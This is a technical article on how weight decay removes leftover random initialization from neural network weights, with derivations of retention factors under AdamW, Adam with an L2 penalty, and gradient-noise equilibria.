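# Weight decay and the traces of random initialization in neural network weights

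## What random initialization leaves in the weights, and what weight decay does

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start at random values, and training changes them step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Weight decay is a common addition to training that also pulls each weight slightly towards zero at every step. Engineers use it mainly because networks trained with it often do better on new examples. It also matters to anyone who wants to understand a network by inspecting its weights, because it shrinks random values left over from the start of training. Without decay, training moves the weights only in directions that affect the error on the examples, so the starting values remain unchanged in all other directions.

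A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by its weight matrix W and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W holds one neuron's weights, one for each input. For example, images in MNIST, a collection of scanned handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 pixels, so a neuron in the first layer has 784 weights. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, an example from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses a layer of 40 such neurons, which has 31,360 weights.

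The starting weights must differ from neuron to neuron, because neurons that start out identical receive identical changes and stay identical. The weights must also be a suitable size. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) describes a common view in large-scale training that initialization mostly keeps signals from exploding or vanishing as they pass through many layers, and matters less for what the network ends up computing. By default, the widely used software library PyTorch draws each weight of an ordinary layer uniformly from the range ±1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. For a layer that takes MNIST images as input, the range is ±0.036.

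Training also needs a loss L, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient ∇L lists, for every weight, how fast L rises as that weight rises. One step of gradient descent moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

W ← W − η∇L

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same rule but computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step.

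### Directions that the gradient never touches

For a single linear layer, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, derive the gradient in one line. With input x, target y and loss L = ½‖Wx − y‖², it is

∇L = (Wx − y)xᵀ = δxᵀ

where δ is the error signal. Every row of this matrix is simply x times a number. A batch of examples gives a sum of such terms, Σ δᵢxᵢᵀ. In a deeper network, or with ReLUs or another loss, only the calculation of δ changes. In a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across an image, the patches under the filter take the place of x.

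If a direction v is at right angles to every input, so that xᵢᵀv = 0 for each example, then (∇L)v = Σ δᵢ(xᵢᵀv) = 0, whatever the errors are. Gradient descent therefore leaves Wv at its initial value, however many steps it takes. In an undated set of slides, *what do neural network weights reliably learn?*, Singh writes the final weights as the initial weights plus a part that lies in the span of the inputs, meaning that it consists of weighted sums of them. A direction such as v is a no-gradient direction, and the random values that survive along it are initialization residue.

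Directions with no gradient must exist whenever a layer has more inputs than there are training examples. Krogh and Hertz (1991) worked this out for a one-layer linear network in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. The weight vectors that fit all the examples form a valley, and the training set gives no basis for choosing among them. MNIST has far more images than pixels, so its no-gradient directions have a different cause. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) points out that the corner pixels are zero in every image. The gradient for a weight on such a pixel is an error signal multiplied by zero, so the weight keeps its random starting value throughout training.

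Plotting a neuron's 784 weights as a 28 × 28 picture, as a scikit-learn example does, makes this visible. *Topology of Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) recorded such first-layer weights during training and found that the shapes of digits emerge from white noise. No shapes can emerge in the corners, so the noise stays there. The scikit-learn page suggests that weights that look unstructured may never have been used. But its example stops after eight passes through the data, and longer training would make the pictures smoother, so a speckled picture may only mean that training stopped early.

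The corner example still holds when a program shifts and rescales the pixels before training, as many do. The usual values for MNIST change the background from 0 to about −0.42, so a corner pixel is constant but not zero, and its weights do receive gradient. But two corner pixels with the same constant value receive the same gradient, so their weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. The speckle shifts in brightness, but its pattern doesn't change.

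*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) contains a neat application of this reasoning. Two sessions of a language model had to work out from a network's weights which dataset it had learned from. The prompt described the input as colour images with three channels. Both sessions noticed that no gap between the channels' weights exceeded 0.385, the largest gap that PyTorch's default initialization allows (the actual maxima were 0.367 and 0.345). They concluded that the three channels had carried identical values, in other words that the images were grey. This was right. The dataset was KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, although both sessions then named MNIST. The deduction is less secure than it looks, however, since a colour network with very little training would also pass the test. The same article has something close to a case of it: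 in a network trained on pictures of fast food, 95.8% of the first-layer weights were still within their initial range. (Being within that range does not make a weight untouched, either. It may have moved and stayed inside.)

### What weight decay adds

The older form of weight decay changes the loss. One adds to L the term ½λ‖W‖², half the sum of the squared weights times a decay strength λ. This is the L2 penalty. Its gradient is λW, so a step of gradient descent becomes

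W ← W − η(∇L + λW) = (1 − ηλ)W − η∇L

Along a direction with no gradient, the last term is zero, so each step multiplies the weights' component in that direction by 1 − ηλ, and what remains of the initialization decays exponentially. Krogh and Hertz proved that even a tiny weight decay therefore selects the shortest weight vector among those that minimize the training loss, which in their linear setting is also the best choice on average. Beneventano and colleagues likewise find that weights on inputs the data do not span, such as the corner pixels, go to zero if and only if training includes weight decay.

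Krogh and Hertz also tried weight decay on NetTalk, a task of pronouncing English text, with a network of about 8,400 weights, and it clearly reduced the error on new words. In their theory, decay helps both by shrinking what remains of the random initial weights and by keeping the network from fitting some of the noise in the training targets. The experiment does not separate these two benefits, so the drop in error does not measure how much harm the leftover initial weights do.

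Most large networks are now trained with a more complex optimizer than gradient descent, such as Adam. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It moves the weight by η times the first average divided by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

This rescaling is what separates the L2 penalty from the newer form of decay. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient λW goes through Adam's division along with everything else, and weights with a history of large gradients get less decay than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed to take the decay out of the optimizer's scaling. In the form now in common use, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives along with a typical decay strength of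 0.1 for language models, the step is

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η × (Adam's rescaled gradient)

AdamW combines Adam with decoupled weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the same fraction per step, whatever its gradients have been. For plain gradient descent, decoupled decay is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty to the loss. In Loshchilov and Hutter's notation, matching the two requires dividing the decay strength by the learning rate, because their decay term does not include the learning rate. They prove that for Adam, no penalty strength reproduces decoupled decay. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) warns that the two forms also differ for SGD with momentum, which averages gradients over several steps. Software often calls both forms "weight decay", so a reported weight decay of 0.01 does not show which form was used.

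The sum in Singh's slides also doesn't hold in general under Adam. If a corner pixel is always zero, its weight still doesn't move, because averages of zero gradients are zero. But suppose that one input is always twice another. The gradients on the two weights are then in the ratio 2 to 1, but Adam makes the two steps nearly equal, so the movement no longer lies in the span of the inputs. Part of it is along a direction in which the loss has no gradient. The weights' final component along that direction is its random initial value plus a by-product of the optimizer.

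### Three legacies of the random start

Residue is only one of the traces that initialization can leave, and decay treats each of them differently.

The simplest case is residue from the initialization that the training data doesn't affect. Nothing counteracts weight decay there, so enough steps can make the residue arbitrarily small. Residue can also become unimportant without shrinking. Singh observes that weights sometimes grow during training, especially with Adam, and that the learned part then dominates the residue.

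Weakly driven weights receive some gradient, but it is small compared with the effect of decay. An example is the weights from a pixel near the edge of the image that is dark in only a handful of scans. Without decay, such a weight can end training as a mixture of its random start and a small learned correction. With decay, it may go to zero or settle at a modest value that the data support, depending on the relative strength of the gradient and the decay. Decay may therefore remove something useful to the network.

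The remaining traces of random initialization are choices set by the starting values, such as which neuron comes to respond to a given stroke. For two-layer networks with mutually orthogonal training inputs, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that, from an early point in training onward, the pattern at initialization determines which neurons respond to which examples. Weight decay cannot undo such choices. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their outgoing connections, leaves the network's function and its sum of squared weights unchanged, so neither the loss nor the decay favours one arrangement over the other.

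Weights can keep their initial signs through training. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) trained a language model from scratch and found that the share of weights whose sign differed from the initial one typically stayed well below the one half expected by chance. In their statistical tests, the signs in several kinds of trained network were close to random. A matrix can have random-looking signs even when no residue of its initial values is left, because a weight can grow tenfold under the gradient without changing sign, and weight decay's multiplication by 1 − ηλ never flips a sign. The test results therefore don't show that these networks consist mostly of residue. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that initialization also leaves preferences for particular tokens (the units of text a language model works with), which depend on the random seed and remain detectable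 throughout later training.

How much decay can erase in practice depends on the rest of the training setup. Das and colleagues trained a small image classifier from starting weights of very different scales. With SGD at a low learning rate, it fitted over 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Raising the learning rate tenfold still left a spread of 23.8 percentage points, and adding an L2 penalty at that higher rate cut the spread to 0.3. This is good evidence that decay can erase the influence of the starting scale, but it doesn't show that decay is necessary, because Adam without decay had already reduced the spread to 4.3 points. The experiment varied the size of the random numbers and measured accuracy, so it provides no evidence about which neuron does which job.

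### Why residue could mislead a reader of weights

Reading from weights means working out what a network computes from its parameters, without running it on data. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) identifies as an obstacle the many parameters that take no part in the computation and may hide its structure. One source it gives is the condition derived above, in which the inputs to a layer do not span all directions, so the weights can vary along the missing ones without changing the outputs on the training data.

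A weight of 0.03 on a corner pixel multiplies zero in every training image, so anyone who looks at the images can avoid mistaking it for a meaningful connection. A no-gradient direction that runs across several inputs is harder to spot. Suppose that two inputs to a neuron are always equal and that their weights are 0.5 and −0.3. Together they add 0.2 times their common value to the neuron's input. The difference between the weights has no effect and may come entirely from the random initialization, but it could easily lead a reader to think that the neuron compares the two inputs. Weak decay would gradually bring both weights close to 0.1, which would remove the misleading difference. In the deeper layers of a large network, nobody knows beforehand which combinations of inputs behave like this, and residue along them would add a little noise to every entry of the weight matrix.

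This is only an argument that residue could mislead, not evidence that it does. Training may usually last long enough for ordinary weight decay to remove the residue, or the learned weights may grow so large that it is hardly noticeable. A weight matrix can also look untidy for other reasons. The optimizer adds noise, and memorizing weights, which fit individual training examples and do not help on new ones, can look just as arbitrary as residue. But memorizing weights are learned, and removing them changes what the network does on its training data. The open questions are how much of the random initialization remains in networks trained in practice, and whether it makes networks trained without strong decay harder to interpret from their weights.

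## Theory: how fast decay shrinks a direction with no gradient

Take a weight that never receives a gradient, such as one on a corner pixel of MNIST, and suppose that the optimizer is AdamW. Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, and nothing else changes it. The learning rate usually varies during training, so let η_t be its value at step t. After T steps the weight is

w_T = w_0 × (1 − η_1λ) × (1 − η_2λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

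The product of the brackets is the retention factor, the fraction of the starting value that remains at the end. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, derive it by writing out AdamW's update from the first step to the last. They call it cumulative weight decay. When x is small, 1 − x almost equals e^(−x), so

w_T ≈ w_0 × exp(−λ × Σ η_t)

where Σ η_t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The approximation is very good at ordinary settings. A thousand steps with ηλ = 0.001 leave 36.77% of the weight by the exact formula and 36.79% by the exponential.

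### The time constant

At a constant learning rate, the weight falls to 1/e (about 37%) of its starting value in 1/(ηλ) steps, a period called the time constant. The weight halves every 0.69 time constants and reaches 1% of its starting value after 4.6. Bordt and colleagues prove that, for any learning rate schedule, at most a fraction f of the starting value remains once training has lasted ln(1/f) / (λ × average learning rate) steps.

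Two pairs of settings show how widely the speed can vary:

| | η = 0.001, λ = 1 | η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time constant | 1,000 steps | about 33,000 steps |
| Half-life | about 690 steps | about 23,000 steps |
| Steps to reach 1% | about 4,600 | about 154,000 |
| Left after 10,000 steps | 0.0045% | 74% |
| Left after 100,000 steps | practically nothing | 5% |

A network can train with weight decay for 10,000 steps and still keep three quarters of its initialization residue. The amount left depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as the decay strength.

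The formula for the time constant depends on the notation. Loshchilov and Hutter leave the learning rate out of the decay term, so their time constant is 1/λ when the schedule multiplier is 1. PyTorch multiplies λ by the learning rate, as Wang and Aitchison (2024) point out in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*. A decay strength of 0.0001 in Loshchilov and Hutter's notation therefore shrinks weights as fast as 0.1 does in PyTorch at a learning rate of 0.001.

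### Learning-rate schedules

Because only the sum of the learning rates matters, the area under a plot of the schedule gives the total decay. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual schedule for language models as a brief rise to a peak learning rate, followed by a cosine-shaped fall to 10% of that peak. It recommends a straight-line fall to zero instead.

After the short warmup, the learning rate averages 55% of its peak under the cosine schedule and 50% under the linear schedule. Over 100,000 steps with a peak of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, a constant learning rate shrinks a weight that receives no gradient to 5% of its initial value, compared with 19% for the cosine schedule and 22% for linear decay to zero. Using the peak learning rate in the time constant formula therefore overstates the decay under these schedules.

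The order of the steps doesn't affect the residue, because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. When the learning rate falls linearly to zero, three quarters of the total exponent accumulates in the first half of training. In the example above, the weight falls to 32% of its initial value by the halfway point and to only 22% after the remaining 50,000 steps. Continuing a run at a very low learning rate removes almost no residue.

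### The weights as a moving average

The retention factor also has a place in a broader description of AdamW. Let u_t be Adam's rescaled gradient at step t. At a constant learning rate the update is

W_t = (1 − ηλ) W_(t−1) + ηλ × (−u_t/λ)

Wang and Aitchison observe that this is an exponential moving average. Each step keeps most of the old value and mixes in a small share, ηλ, of a new one. The average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, so the initialization and the contributions of past updates decay with the same time constant.

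The initial weights are one more term in this average. Their coefficient is the retention factor, and all the coefficients add up to 1. Bergsma and colleagues extend the description to changing learning rates. The order of the learning rates then affects the coefficients of the updates but not the coefficient of the initial weights, which is the product of the factors (1 − ηλ) from each step. This product is approximately (1 − average ηλ) raised to the number of steps.

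How much of a weight comes from its initial value depends on the size of the other terms as well as on the initial value's coefficient. With λ = 0.1, the term −u_t/λ can be as large as 10 when the gradient keeps pointing the same way, whereas a first-layer MNIST weight starts below 0.036. An initial value with a coefficient of 0.2 then makes up very little of the weight. If a weight has no gradient, every other term is zero, so the weight consists entirely of its initial value, scaled by 0.2.

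Wang and Aitchison also looked for the best time constant. They trained two kinds of image classifier on subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a language model with 124 million parameters on a quarter, half and all of a text collection. The best time constant, measured in passes through the data, stayed roughly the same as the dataset grew. If engineers keep both this time constant and the number of training passes fixed, a larger dataset increases the number of steps in each by the same proportion. The retention factor then doesn't change, so more data does not by itself erase more of the initialization.

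Larger models can keep more of their initialization. A widely used recipe called μP lowers the learning rate in inverse proportion to a layer's width. If λ stays the same, doubling the width doubles the time constant, and a retention factor of 5% would become 22% over the same number of steps. Wang and Aitchison recommend raising λ in proportion to the width, which restores the original time constant.

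Bergsma and colleagues argue that raising λ is a poor way to move a network away from its starting point. Each update enters the average with a factor of 1/λ, so stronger decay also shrinks the learned part. Raising the learning rate η doesn't have this drawback. Their argument is about the network as a whole, but a weight with no gradient has no updates to weaken, so doubling λ and doubling η have the same effect on it.

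The retention factor describes what remains of the initialization more exactly than what remains of learning. Bordt and colleagues trained a language model on text that included benchmark questions, then continued training on new text with four decay strengths. In every case, the model's advantage on those questions faded faster than the retention factor did. The advantage could fade even without decay, because later gradients can overwrite the effect of earlier ones. In a direction that never has a gradient, only decay can shrink the initial value, so it shrinks at exactly the rate the formula gives.

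### Where the decay ends

An L2 penalty leads to a simple description of the final weights. The penalty adds λW to the gradient, so training can come to rest only where the two parts cancel, ∇L + λW = 0. If L is the average loss over N examples, this gives

W = −(1/λ) × (1/N) Σ δᵢxᵢᵀ

As before, xᵢ is the layer's input for example i and δᵢ is the error signal. The final weights are a weighted sum of the inputs, with nothing left over from initialization, so Wv = 0 for any direction v at right angles to every input.

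The result holds for every layer of a nonlinear network, and for any optimizer that reaches such a point, because the condition involves only the loss and the penalty. A deeper layer's inputs change while the earlier layers learn, but the result depends only on the final inputs. The weights must therefore also lose their component along any direction that had a gradient early in training and then lost it, provided that training continues long enough afterwards.

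The formula does not set the same limit on weights that memorize training examples. A weighted sum of training inputs can fit individual examples, so a network with no residue of its initialization can still contain weights that look arbitrary. A real training run may also stop long before it converges, and the retention factor is then the better guide.

Krogh and Hertz worked out the approach to this end state for a linear network with one output. They rotated the coordinates so that each direction r evolves independently. Let a_r measure how strongly the training inputs vary along that direction, and let u_r be the component of the correct weights there. With time t as the accumulated learning rate, their equation becomes

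dw_r/dt = a_r(u_r − w_r) − λw_r

If the inputs have no component along r, then a_r = 0 and the solution is w_r(0) × e^(−λt), the same exponential law as above. Without decay (λ = 0), the weight keeps its initial value. If a_r is positive, the initial value fades as e^(−(a_r + λ)t), so learning erases it even when λ = 0, though slowly if a_r is small.

Krogh and Hertz also found that the two benefits of decay depend differently on λ. The best λ for limiting the fitting of noise in the targets is the variance of the noise divided by the average squared size of the correct weights. Any positive λ is enough to remove residue, given unlimited time.

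Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculated what residue costs a network trained without decay. In their model, a linear "student" network learns from examples that a "teacher" network with random weights has generated. If there are half as many examples as weights, half of the directions have a_r = 0 and never learn. They call these directions the frozen subspace. Along each of them, the expected squared difference between the student's and the teacher's weights stays at

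σ_w² + σ_0²

where σ_w is the typical size of the teacher's weights and σ_0 that of the student's initial weights. The σ_w² comes from missing information, and decay can't supply it. The σ_0² comes from the residue. If the student starts with weights as large as the teacher's, removing the residue halves the error from the frozen subspace. Starting with very small weights achieves nearly the same thing, and Advani and Saxe conclude that networks with few examples per weight need small initial weights to generalize well.

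*Minnorm training* (2018) tests the effect of residue on generalization more directly than the NetTalk experiment, which mixed residue with noise. It compares ordinary gradient descent on a linear network with a method that shrinks the weights in the frozen subspace. The second method eventually did as well on new examples as a network with its frozen weights deleted. Its final test error was the same at every initial scale, while the error under gradient descent grew with the initial scale. So residue harms generalization in linear networks with large initial weights. The comparison doesn't show whether it also does so in the networks people actually use, which start with much smaller weights.

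Part of the theory carries over to nonlinear networks. Beneventano and colleagues' result on inputs absent from the data also covers ReLU networks, where the decay is again exponential under both gradient descent and SGD. For flat directions in general, Krogh and Hertz give only a local argument. The set of solutions in a nonlinear network is curved, so a direction that is flat at one point may be steep a little further on, and the exponential law holds only near a given point.

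### Adam with an L2 penalty

With SGD, momentum alone makes the L2 penalty and decoupled decay act at different speeds. At the usual momentum of 0.9, the penalty's gradient accumulates over about ten steps, so the L2 penalty shrinks weights about ten times as fast as decoupled decay. The difference is far larger with Adam.

Suppose that the loss gradient on a weight is exactly zero. With an L2 penalty, the only gradient left is λw. Adam divides a running average of λw by the square root of a running average of (λw)², and λ cancels. The first step therefore has length η whatever the decay strength. The weight moves towards zero at a nearly steady pace and reaches it in roughly |w_0|/η steps. (It takes somewhat longer in practice, because the average of squares still includes the larger gradients from the start.)

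For a weight of 0.036 and a learning rate of 0.001, that is a few dozen steps. AdamW with the same learning rate and a decay strength of 0.0005 has a time constant of two million steps.

λ matters again once the weight is tiny. Adam adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and Loshchilov and Hutter give its default value as 10⁻⁸. With λ = 0.0005, the penalty's gradient is as small as ε when the weight is down to about 0.00002. Below that size, the step depends on λ/ε and shrinks along with the weight.

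Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) analysed this case in *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks*. They derived a doubly exponential rate of decay that applies until the weight first changes sign. The whole descent still cannot take much fewer than |w_0|/η steps, because each Adam step is only about η long. They also proved that if the weight settles, it settles at zero. In a numerical test, a weight fell from 0.2 and then oscillated around 10⁻¹⁰.

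They also trained a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons on MNIST for 100 passes, with a penalty strength of 0.0005 and a learning rate that started at 0.001 and halved every 25 passes. With Adam, 70% of the neurons ended with incoming weight vectors shorter than 10⁻¹⁵. None did with momentum SGD, or with Adam when there was no penalty. Accuracy stayed between 98.35% and 98.45% in all three cases.

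These neurons lost their gradient for a different reason than the corner pixels did. When a ReLU neuron outputs zero for an example, that example adds nothing to the gradient on the neuron's incoming weights. If the neuron is rarely active, the penalty dominates the gradient. Yaguchi and colleagues tested this explanation with the leaky ReLU, which lets some gradient through when the neuron is off. The incoming weights of rarely active neurons shrank less, as expected.

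The run lasted about 94,000 steps, and its learning rates add up to about 44. Multiplying that sum by the weight decay of 0.0005 gives an exponent of 0.022 in the retention factor, so AdamW with the same settings would have left 98% of a weight that received no gradient. Depending on the form of decay, a published "weight decay of 0.0005" could mean that training removed the residue completely or left almost all of it.

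However, many of the neurons in the MNIST result probably received an occasional gradient, so their weights were weakly driven rather than pure residue. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) likewise finds that Adam strengthens the L2 penalty where gradients are low, and attributes part of the effect to Adam's tendency to learn more selective features. Coupled decay under Adam removes residue quickly, but it can also remove weights that the data support only weakly.

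Adam doesn't always shrink such a direction quickly. In the example of two inputs that are always equal, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3, the loss has no gradient along the difference between the weights, but each weight does receive a gradient. Adam divides the penalty by the typical size g of that gradient, so the difference shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/g per step. This is a thousand times as fast as decoupled decay if g is 0.001, and a tenth as fast if g is 10. AdamW avoids this dependence on g because its rescaled gradients on the two weights are equal and cancel in the difference, which therefore follows the retention factor exactly.

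### When Adam moves a direction that has no gradient

The cancellation depends on the two inputs being equal. If the first input is always twice the second, every input vector is a multiple of (2, 1), and so is every loss gradient. The gradient therefore has no component along (1, −2), which is at right angles to (2, 1), but Adam still moves the weights in that direction.

On the first step, Adam's two running averages contain only one gradient, so dividing one by the square root of the other leaves only the gradient's sign, and both weights move by η. The step lies along (1, 1), which has a component along (1, −2):

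(1, 1) = 0.6 × (2, 1) − 0.2 × (1, −2)

Later steps also lie along (1, 1), apart from the tiny effect of ε.

Suppose the correct output for the input (2, 1) is 3 and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent ends at (1.2, 0.6) and Adam at (1, 1), and both give the right output. But Adam's solution has a component of −0.2 × (1, −2), although the loss never had a gradient in that direction and the component can't be left over from random initialization.

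*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general version for linear models that start at zero. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and y the list of labels, each 1 or −1. If the weights sign(Xᵀy) give outputs proportional to y, then Adam and two related optimizers converge to a multiple of sign(Xᵀy), in which all nonzero weights have the same size. Gradient descent and SGD converge to the shortest solution, which lies in the span of the inputs.

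The difference can affect predictions on new examples. Wilson and colleagues construct a dataset in which one feature equals the label, two features are always 1 and the rest each occur in a single example. The adaptive methods give the label feature no more weight than either constant feature. The two constant features together therefore outweigh it, and the adaptive methods classify every new example as positive. SGD makes no errors, provided that positive examples aren't too rare in the training set. The dataset is deliberately extreme, and it shows only that what an optimizer adds in no-gradient directions can harm predictions.

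This happens because Adam rescales each weight separately. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) distinguishes such methods from those that rescale with a full matrix, such as Newton's method. Full-matrix methods keep their updates in the span of the inputs, as gradient descent does. For some methods that leave the span, the paper proves that the component outside it converges to a fixed point. For others, it is hard to tell whether that component converges.

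AdamW's decay doesn't remove this by-product. In the (2, 1) example every rescaled gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so after T steps the weights are

w_T = R × w_0 + c × (1, 1)

where R is the retention factor and c a number that depends on the training. The residue R × w_0 shrinks exponentially, as before. The part along (1, 1) persists for as long as the data require an output, and with it a component along (1, −2). An L2 penalty has a different end state even under Adam. If training comes to rest, the stationary-point formula applies, and the component along (1, −2) is zero.

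The exponential law under AdamW is therefore exact for individual weights with no gradient, such as those on pixels that are always zero. For a no-gradient direction that involves several weights, the law is exact for what remains of the initial value but not for the total, which may include a contribution from Adam. A large component in such a direction therefore does not prove that residue of the initial value has survived. Anyone who has saved the initial weights can isolate the optimizer's contribution in that direction by multiplying those weights by the retention factor and subtracting the result from the final weights.

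## Theory: directions with weak or noisy gradients

Most weights in a network receive a nonzero gradient, though it may be weak or mostly noise. Decay then doesn't bring these weights to zero, and their final values may be unrelated to their initialization.

### Weak signals

The simplest model of a weight that the data supports is a loss shaped like a parabola around a target value w*:

L = ½h(w − w*)²

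The curvature h measures how steeply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its target. With an L2 penalty, gradient descent then follows Krogh and Hertz's equation for a single direction, with h in place of a_r and w* in place of u_r. As before, the initial error fades exponentially, at a rate of η(h + λ) per step. The weight comes to rest where h(w − w*) + λw = 0, which is at

w = w* × h/(h + λ)

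If h is ten times λ, the weight ends at 10/11 of its target, or 91%. If h is a tenth of λ, it ends at 1/11, or 9%.

For these two curvatures, the weight after 5/(ηλ) steps, five time constants of the decay, consists of the following shares of its initial value and its target:

| Curvature | Training | Share of initial value left | Share of target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 10λ | without decay | practically none | 100% |
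| h = 10λ | with decay | practically none | 91% |
| h = λ/10 | without decay | 61% | 39% |
| h = λ/10 | with decay | 0.4% | 9% |

For the weaker signal, decay removes nearly all of the residue, but the network also learns only about a quarter of what it would have learned by then without decay. With much longer training, the weight without decay would reach its target.

A weight can be important even if its gradient is weak. In a linear model with squared error, h is the average squared value of the input, so a pixel that is fully bright in one image out of 1,000 and black in the rest has h = 0.001. A penalty of λ = 0.0001 leaves that pixel's weight at 91% of its unpenalized value, and λ = 0.01 leaves it at 9%, even if the pixel determines the answer for the images in which it is bright.

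A nonlinear network may never start to learn a weak signal, because the gradient on a weight can depend on the size of the weights and so be small while they are small. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) analyses Adam with an L2 penalty in this situation. Above a certain penalty strength, the penalty's gradient dominates the loss gradient from the first step, and the network learns nothing useful.

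AdamW has a different resting point. *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the condition as

(average gradient)/√v + λw = 0

where v is Adam's running average of squared gradients, and the tiny constant ε is left out here. Let g = √v be the typical size of the gradient from a single batch. For the parabola, the weight then rests at w* × h/(h + λg). With λ = 0.1 and g = 0.001, decay costs as much signal as an L2 penalty of 0.0001 would. AdamW therefore spares a weak signal if the gradients on that weight are small from batch to batch. It removes most of a weak signal that comes with large, noisy gradients.

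### New noise in place of old

Gradient noise also moves the weights. If the average loss does not depend on a weight, the weight's gradient is zero on average, but each batch still pushes it slightly up or down. Adam rescales the gradient, so its steps are about the same size whether the raw gradients are around 0.1 or 0.00001.

If the rescaled gradients u_t behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the weight follows

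w_(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)w_t − ηu_t

Squaring both sides and averaging over the noise, written E, gives

E[w²_(t+1)] = (1 − ηλ)² E[w²_t] + η²

The cross term vanishes because the new noise is independent of the current weight. Decay removes a share of about 2ηλ of the mean square at each step, and noise adds η². The two balance when the root-mean-square size of the weight is

√(η/(2λ))

In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) derive this result for the weight vectors of whole neurons. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, it comes to 0.039, about twice the standard deviation of 0.02 that many language models start with. As decay erases the initial random values, the optimizer replaces them with larger ones.

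After 10,000 steps at these settings, a weight still contains 74% of its initial value, but new noise already makes up three quarters of its mean square. After 100,000 steps, the initial value contributes less than 0.1% of the mean square. Without decay, the initial value would remain in full, and the accumulated noise would reach a standard deviation of 0.095 by that point. Stronger decay reduces the noise, but halving it requires four times the decay strength.

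A weight whose gradient is exactly zero receives none of this noise, so it shrinks to zero. After a long enough run with AdamW, the weight on an MNIST corner pixel would be close to zero, while a weight with a tiny but noisy gradient could stay near 0.039. Plain SGD has no such jump because it doesn't rescale gradients. The noise in the weight settles at σ√(η/(2λ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the raw gradient, so a tiny σ leaves a tiny weight.

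Adam's noise can also move the weights along a no-gradient direction that involves several weights. In the earlier example, where one input is always twice the other, a noisy gradient moves the weights back and forth along (1, 1), which is partly along the no-gradient direction (1, −2). When both weights have a jitter of 0.039, the component in that direction has a typical length of about 0.017, and further training at the same settings does not remove it.

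### How well the noise model fits

The calculation assumes that noise outweighs the average gradient, which Kosson and colleagues expect when batches are small. It also assumes that the learning rate and the noise statistics stay constant throughout training, and that the noise doesn't depend on the weight itself. In some networks it does, and small batches can then shrink the weights. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) use a similar model in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* and describe it as deliberately idealized, since it leaves out the learning signal and the differences between layers.

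Adam's steps are not independent either. Its running average spreads each gradient over about ten steps, which makes each step smaller and similar to the ones before it. Kosson and colleagues account for this by adding up everything one gradient eventually contributes to the weights. This total is the same size as a step without momentum, so the equilibrium formula does not depend on momentum.

They then compared the theory with real training. In a network at equilibrium, the weight vectors keep a steady length but continue to turn, and the theory also predicts how fast they turn. It fitted very well for a modified version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, in which the length of each neuron's weight vector has no effect on the output. For ordinary GPT-2 it was a reasonable approximation in most layers. In one GPT-2 run with η = 0.0005 and λ = 0.5, where the formula gives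 a typical weight of 0.022, the gradients consistently pushed the weights slightly outwards, which weakened the effect of the decay, but the predictions were still reasonably accurate. On a small translation task, the decay was too weak for training to reach equilibrium.

A good fit to the length of the weights doesn't show that the weights are noise. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (Ding, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a 70-million-parameter language model. Ding trained it for 20,000 steps with λ = 0.01 and a learning rate that peaked at 0.001 and fell to a tenth of that. The root-mean-square weight rose from 0.021 to 0.087. The retention factor is about 90%, so the initial values were almost intact, yet they account for less than 5% of the final mean square.

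Momentum aligns steps with the existing weights even when the gradients are pure noise, because each step resembles recent steps that are already part of the weights. Ding attributes the early growth mainly to this alignment and interprets it as the learning signal. But based on the update size that Wen and colleagues derive for AdamW, pure noise at Ding's momentum setting would make alignment responsible for about 95% of the growth before decay, the same share as in Ding's measurements at step 250. With the run's learning rates, the noise equation also gives a final weight size of about 0.086, close to the measured 0.087, although it overestimates the size earlier in the run.

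The network learned, so its weights can't be pure noise. But we can't use the weights' growth, or the alignment of that growth, to determine how much of them is signal.

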